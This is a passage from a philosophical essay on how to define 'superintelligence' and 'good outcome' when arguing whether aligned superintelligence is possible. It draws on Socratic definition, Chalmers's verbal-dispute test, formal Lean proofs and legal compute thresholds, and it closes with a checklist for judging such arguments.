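A definition of intelligence could include moral insight. If it requires only that an intelligent agent *knows* what is right, the orthogonality thesis may still be true, because the agent might not care. If it also requires the agent to *act* on what it knows, the thesis is false, and every superintelligence has morally good goals by definition. The existence claim then becomes much easier to prove, provided such a system is possible and its good goals lead to a good outcome.

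Refusing to call a machine intelligent would not make anyone safer. Yudkowsky points out that a paperclip maximiser able to build Dyson spheres, enormous structures that capture a star's energy, is just as powerful whether or not we call it intelligent. A pessimist who worried about that machine would still worry about it.

Bostrom avoided the word "rationality" for a similar reason. He cited the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future except for what will happen to him on Tuesdays. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be brilliant at making plans.

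*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses "wisdom" for the ability to question goals and "intelligence" for the ability to pursue them. This is clearer than using one word for both, because people can then ask whether a system might have one without the other.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values on factual grounds. It argues that the two evolved together in living things, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may well be true of organisms, but it doesn't show that no machine could separate the two. It also doesn't show that values which come with intelligence are good for people, since evolved values can be bad for people, as a mosquito's are.

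### Possible combinations and likely ones

The orthogonality thesis concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. "Orthogonal" sounds like "uncorrelated", so some people take the thesis to mean that a system's intelligence is no evidence of its goals. But a combination can be possible even when the traits are strongly correlated. Height and foot size are, for example, and a man who is two metres tall could still have very small feet.

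Intelligence and goals might be correlated too. Most developers want their systems to have goals that are compatible with human life, so such goals should be more common in those systems than in randomly chosen designs. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that competition favours agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open. It accepts that other combinations are logically possible and doesn't claim the favoured goals would be compatible with human life.

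Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal that respects people. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare. Neither point shows how likely a bad goal is.

You need that probability to estimate the risk, but not to give an existence proof. Häggström puts the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%, and refers readers to a book for his reasons.

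## Deciding whether to define first or argue first

Müller and Cannon found two meanings of "intelligence" in an argument that many people had accepted without defining the word. Their finding could be taken to support the rule that people should agree on definitions before they argue about anything. Socrates is the best-known supporter of that rule.

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, a man is about to prosecute his own father for murder. As Cohen recounts in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety*, the man tells a surprised Socrates that prosecuting is pious and that holding back would be impious. Socrates asks whether he knows enough about piety to be sure, and they start looking for a definition. An example of piety isn't enough because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works* entry, the definition has to name a feature that all and only pious acts share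 and that explains why they are pious.

Wolfsdorf (2004), in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, argues that Plato's Socrates held two strict principles about virtues:

- If you don't know what a virtue is, you can't know whether anything is an example of it.
- If you don't know what a virtue is, you can't know anything ethically important about it, such as whether people can teach it.

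Applied to superintelligence, the first of these principles implies that nobody without a definition could know whether Roko's lookup table is a superintelligence. The second implies that nobody without a definition could know whether superintelligence can turn out well, so optimists and pessimists would both have to stop arguing.

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo argued on the Cambridge Blog in 2017 that we can't get very far in discussing the perils of superintelligence without an effective way to measure intelligence. He regards intelligence as a collection of many abilities with no gold standard, which makes even "human-level" a doubtful idea. Measurement matters for questions of degree, such as how much more dangerous a system becomes when its abilities double. But people can recognize large differences before they can measure them. They could tell boiling water from ice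 long before they had thermometers, and could hardly have checked the first thermometers without that ability.

Ambiguity has done some damage to the debate about AI. Eden (2016) reports in *The Singularity Controversy* that people used "singularity" both for the arrival of superintelligent AI, often expected to be a disaster, and for humans enhancing their own minds, usually expected to be wonderful. Newspapers mixed the two up. But asking whether a writer means machines or enhanced humans is enough to clear up this confusion, without defining either.

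Eden also complains that the difficulty of defining "artificial intelligence" makes its risks harder to assess. Nobody knows which capabilities are coming, how soon, or how likely people are to lose control of them. These gaps are serious, but a definition wouldn't fill them, just as seismologists can't predict the next earthquake by defining "earthquake" perfectly.

In the abstract of *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres give an engineering version of the argument. They argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard principles, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. A tester can check a kettle against a written list of what it should do, such as boil up to 1.7 litres and switch off when empty, but nobody can write such a list for a machine that is supposed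 to do everything.

This argument is a good reason to doubt the know-how claim. But the testers lack a specification of the system, which a definition of the word "superintelligence" would not give them. The law defines "car" exactly, and a mechanic still has to know how the brakes on a particular model should work. The argument is also weak against an existence proof, because the person giving the proof can choose an example and specify it completely.

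### What people can know without a definition

In 1966, the philosopher Peter Geach gave the name "Socratic fallacy" to the idea that people must define a word before they can recognise examples of it. "We know heaps of things", he wrote, without being able to define the words we use to express them. He also thought that Socrates' rule leaves people stuck, because they would need examples to find a definition and so could never start.

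Geach thought that people have to broadly agree on either some examples or a criterion to have a useful argument. If they agree on examples, they can look for a criterion that fits them, and if they agree on a criterion, they can check whether a given example meets it. If they agree on neither, they don't know whether they mean the same thing, and the discussion is futile except by luck.

Geach's condition is a better rule than either "define first" or "argue first", and it explains why Roko and drocta made so little progress. They disagreed about the example, since drocta didn't accept the table as a superintelligence, and about the criterion. Agreement on either would have been enough to get them started.

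Some scholars defend Socrates by denying that he held the strict principles. In the *Laches* he accepts that soldiers who stay in rank are brave, adds other brave people and asks what they all have in common. On this reading, people need a definition only for difficult cases, such as the one in the *Euthyphro*. There, a labourer had killed a slave, and Euthyphro's father tied the labourer up and left him in a ditch, where he died. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith hold that you can recognise some examples without a definition but need one to judge in general, as an expert does. J. H. Lesher holds that a definition is only one way of knowing that something is an example.

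Wolfsdorf doesn't think the texts support these readings. He counts twenty-five proposed definitions in six dialogues and finds only one case where Socrates collects examples and asks what they share.

Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, argues that Socrates did put definitions first and that this isn't a fallacy. Knowledge in Plato's sense requires an explanation, so people can have well-founded beliefs about examples before they have knowledge of them. As Wolfsdorf quotes him, Prior thinks it is sensible to start with examples you are fairly confident about, find a criterion that fits most of them, and then use it to remove those that don't belong. Zoologists did something similar when they stopped counting whales as fish. If Prior is right, even a strict Socratic can start arguing about superintelligence without a definition, as long as nobody claims to *know* the answer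 yet.

Wolfsdorf also explains why Socrates cared so much about definitions in ethics and so little elsewhere. In the *Euthyphro*, Socrates observes that people can settle disagreements about numbers by calculating, and disagreements about size or weight by measuring or weighing. They have no such procedure for disagreements about right and wrong, so they become angry with each other. A definition would give them a standard for settling these disagreements.

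Anyone who wants a definition before the argument starts would probably gain more from asking for one of "good" than one of "superintelligent". People can test whether a system outperforms a team of experts, even if they disagree about how much it has to win by. That makes "superintelligent" a little more like "heavy", since people can settle disputes about weight by using a scale. "Good outcome" is closer to "pious", which has no comparable test.

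Yudkowsky and Soares point out that something can be dangerous before anyone has defined it. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that people made fire before they understood the chemistry of combustion, and that people are well on their way to building intelligent machines without understanding intelligence. The fact that humans won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years while chimpanzees won none shows that there is something to explain, even without a theory of intelligence.

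Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a working definition in which a superintelligence vastly outstrips human intelligence, and neither individuals nor real-world groups of people can compete with it in any practically important domain. They call their definitions in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* "very rough" but good enough, because their argument uses only broad claims, such as that AI will surpass humans at some point and that powerful AIs will probably pursue goals of their own. They also think an AI could cause human extinction without being superintelligent, so their warning hardly depends on where superintelligence begins.

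This is a reasonable defence of a warning. They compare their position to seeing a truck coming, and people in its path don't need to know its exact weight. An existence proof is more demanding because it has to show that a particular example counts as superintelligent, and the rougher the definition, the further the example has to be above the threshold. Their definition also includes the disputed claim that groups of people couldn't compete at all. They call this an assumption and promise reasons for it in a later chapter, so a critic can reject it and still discuss the rest.

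Genewein and colleagues left their DeepMind threshold coarse for a different reason. They treat intelligence as a continuum and ask how AI might get from the level of a typical person to superintelligence, which requires two points that are clearly far apart but not an exact boundary. They accept that a system at expert level in everything, and no better, would arguably be a form of superintelligence between those two points. They make no finer distinctions because nothing in their report depends on them. An argument that did depend on exactly where superintelligence begins would need a more precise definition.

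### Banning the word

People can often find out whether they need a definition by trying to do without the word. The philosopher David Chalmers begins *Verbal Disputes* (2011) with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the tree is always between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "go round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then to one side, behind it and to the other side. Once people distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

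Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. He proposes a test:

1. Ban the word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the two people still disagree about, and not just because of another word. It has to be part of the original dispute, which roughly means that if they came to agree on the new sentence, they would agree on the old one too.
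3. If there is such a sentence, argue about that. If there isn't, the dispute was probably verbal.

Two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else they can observe. Once they stop using the word "planet", they may have nothing left to dispute about Pluto. But two people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer will probably also disagree about whether he stabbed someone.

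The test can fail when a language has very few words for something, because banning one may leave people unable to express a real disagreement. Chalmers gives the example of a language whose only moral word is "good". The same problem could arise in arguments about superintelligence. People who ban "good outcome" can still ask whether everyone survives, stays healthy and remains free. But two people might agree on all of that and still disagree about whether the outcome is good, and their disagreement wouldn't necessarily be only about a word.

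Yudkowsky gives similar advice in an essay on Read the Sequences, named after the party game Taboo, in which players describe a word without using it or several related words. His example is whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One person means acoustic vibrations and the other means an experience of hearing, so they agree once they stop using "sound". He warns against substituting a synonym or a newly invented word. By that rule, "overwhelming superintelligence" doesn't help much until somebody describes what such a system can do.

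Banning a word can also reveal disagreement among the people who use it. Yudkowsky imagines a group of futurists, at least half of whom expect artificial intelligence within thirty years. They congratulate each other on their consensus, but if asked to describe what they expect to see, without words like "computers" or "think", they may turn out to expect very different things.

Roko and drocta both think that an aligned superintelligence is possible, so their dispute is a good one to test. Chalmers's "subscript gambit" is a version of the test for such cases, and it gives each person's meaning its own label. Superintelligence₁ is any computational process that achieves the best possible outcome, as Roko stipulated, and superintelligence₂ is a program more intelligent than any human in some reasonable sense, as drocta asked.

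Roko and drocta both expect that a good superintelligence₂ is possible. They could also agree that Roko's proof, if its other steps work, is only about superintelligence₁. They would then have no disagreement left about what machines can do. But if Roko insisted that the table really is more intelligent than any human, they would have a substantive disagreement, like the one Block and McDermott had about lookup tables.

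The remaining question is whether people who call aligned superintelligence impossible are denying the claim about superintelligence₁ or the claim about superintelligence₂. This is a question about words, but as Chalmers observes, words matter when the way people use them is under discussion. Roko offered the proof as a reply to other people, so whether it succeeds depends on what those people meant. Roko and drocta couldn't settle this between themselves, but they could have asked some pessimists which claim they were denying.

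The test is just as useful for an optimist and a pessimist. They might ask whether any possible program could do a whole research field's work for ten years without killing anyone or taking control of any government. If the pessimist says no, they have a real disagreement, which they can argue about without using the word "superintelligence". If the pessimist says yes but still calls aligned superintelligence impossible, they can look for a harder task.

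We should be slow to call other people's disputes merely verbal. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* points out that philosophers tend to choose their words carefully, so anyone who accuses them of talking past each other has a heavy burden of proof. People arguing about AI on forums are usually less careful, but the accusation still needs evidence. Chalmers also allows that a dispute can be partly verbal, and many arguments about superintelligence probably are.

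### What a formal proof adds

Another way to deal with unclear words is to write the argument in mathematics. Roko tried something like this, but mishka, who agreed with the conclusion, doubted that it helped. It was already obvious to mishka that a very capable system could choose not to do harm. A formal proof of something that already seems obvious has to meet a very high standard to make anyone more certain. Even if a computer has checked every step, the proof may not describe reality accurately. For example, mishka doubted Roko's assumption that the world is computable, since an AI could use a physical random number generator.

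A little probability theory makes mishka's point more exact. Let $p$ be your confidence in a claim before you see the proof, and let $q$ be your confidence that the assumptions of the proof fit the real world. Suppose you treat the two as independent at first. A valid proof rules out only the case in which the assumptions fit and the claim is false, which had probability $q(1-p)$. Your new confidence should be

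$$\frac{p}{1-q(1-p)}.$$

If you are 95% confident in the claim and think the assumptions have a 20% chance of fitting, the proof raises your confidence to only about 96%. To reach 99%, you would have to be about 81% confident in the assumptions. If you start at 50% and still give the assumptions a 20% chance, the proof raises your confidence to about 56%. So a formal proof with doubtful assumptions is more useful to people who are undecided, but still not very useful.

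Mathematicians often faced this problem in 2026. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer program such as Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. It has since retracted three, none of them checked in Lean, because of a sign error.

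But a checker can verify only the statement it receives. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recommends tests to run before relying on AI-written code. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Xena as reporting that about 290 of OpenAI's results came with Lean code, and that in around 38 of them the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that the paper had Lean code could easily have assumed that it did.

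The written argument and the checked one can also differ. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the proof in ordinary mathematical language. Their argument implies that checking the Lean proof doesn't check the written one, but it isn't an objection to the Lean proof itself. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the theorems about safety tests, this result rules out a method that works for every text, but a careful reader may still be able to check a particular translation.

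The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, shows how little people may need to check. Claude worked for eleven days and produced about 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic, people wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a separate program confirmed that the theorem Claude proved matches the statement in the mathematicians' standard library. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* explains that people still have to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended, because a checker can't guarantee it.

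For Fermat's Last Theorem this is easy, because the line contains only whole numbers, addition and powers, and everyone agrees what those are. A line stating that a good superintelligence exists would contain two words that people don't agree on. Suppose somebody formalised Roko's proof using these definitions:

$$S(x) := \text{Best}(x), \qquad G(x) := \text{Best}(x),$$

where $\text{Best}(x)$ means that $x$ achieves the best reachable outcome. The existence claim then becomes

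$$\exists x\,\big(\text{Best}(x) \wedge \text{Best}(x)\big),$$

which is just the claim that something achieves the best reachable outcome. Lean would accept a correct proof of this, and drocta's objection would be as good as before.

Formalising the argument lets anyone see in the first line that "superintelligent" and "good" have become the same condition, which is easy to miss in ordinary language. People who formalise an argument about superintelligence may therefore learn more from writing the definitions than from running the checker.

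### Where people need an exact line

Sometimes a definition has to draw an exact line. A judge must rule that a company either broke the law or complied with it, even if the case is borderline. Chalmers makes the same point about contracts, using the Monty Python sketch in which a man has paid five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he should get his money back depends on what counts as an argument.

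Legislators can avoid defining "superintelligence" by choosing something easier to measure. California's SB 53, a 2025 law about the most advanced AI models, applies to developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ basic arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, so two developers with equally dangerous models can have different duties because their revenues differ slightly.

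A legal threshold on training compute, such as $10^{26}$ operations, is a sensible way to decide who has to file reports, because companies can work out in advance whether the law covers them. But it would be a poor way to decide what counts as a superintelligence, because an inefficient developer could use that much compute to train a useless model, and a better method might produce a far more capable one with less. An existence proof that uses a legal threshold as a premise needs a separate argument that everything above it is superintelligent.

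Forecasts also need exact wording. In 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later.

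AI has advanced too much since 2023 for either date to be of much use now, but the gap between them is still a useful warning, because the answers were inconsistent even though both questions were more exact than "When will there be superintelligence?" Anyone who quotes such a forecast should quote the question too. A bet on the arrival of superintelligence also needs a test for the system to pass, a date, and a person who decides whether it has passed.

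An argument about what is possible seldom needs a fixed definition of superintelligence. If a proof gives an example far above every threshold people might reasonably set, nobody has to choose one.

### A checklist for building or judging an argument

1. Write down whether you are dealing with the existence claim, the impossibility claim, the universal claim, the forecast or the know-how claim. State whether "possible" means free of contradiction, allowed by physics or achievable by people.
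2. Ban "superintelligence" and ask both sides to describe what the system can do. If they no longer disagree about anything except the word, ask whose use of the word matters and why.
3. Ask whether a court, a contract or a bet depends on the answer. If so, stipulate an exact line now and don't treat it as a discovery about superintelligence.
4. Find either an example or a criterion that both sides accept. If they accept neither, work on that before going any further.
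5. For an existence proof, choose a sufficient condition for superintelligence and another for a good outcome. For an impossibility proof, choose necessary conditions instead. Ask the other side whether they accept them.
6. Replace both words with the chosen conditions everywhere in the argument. Read each premise again and check that it is still believable.
7. In an existence proof, check that a single system meets both conditions at the same time. In an impossibility proof, check that the conclusion is about the systems themselves, and not about people's ability to test or predict them.
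8. Formalise the argument only if the premises are believable enough for the extra certainty to matter. Then ask somebody who didn't write the proof to compare its definitions and its final line with the claim in step 1.
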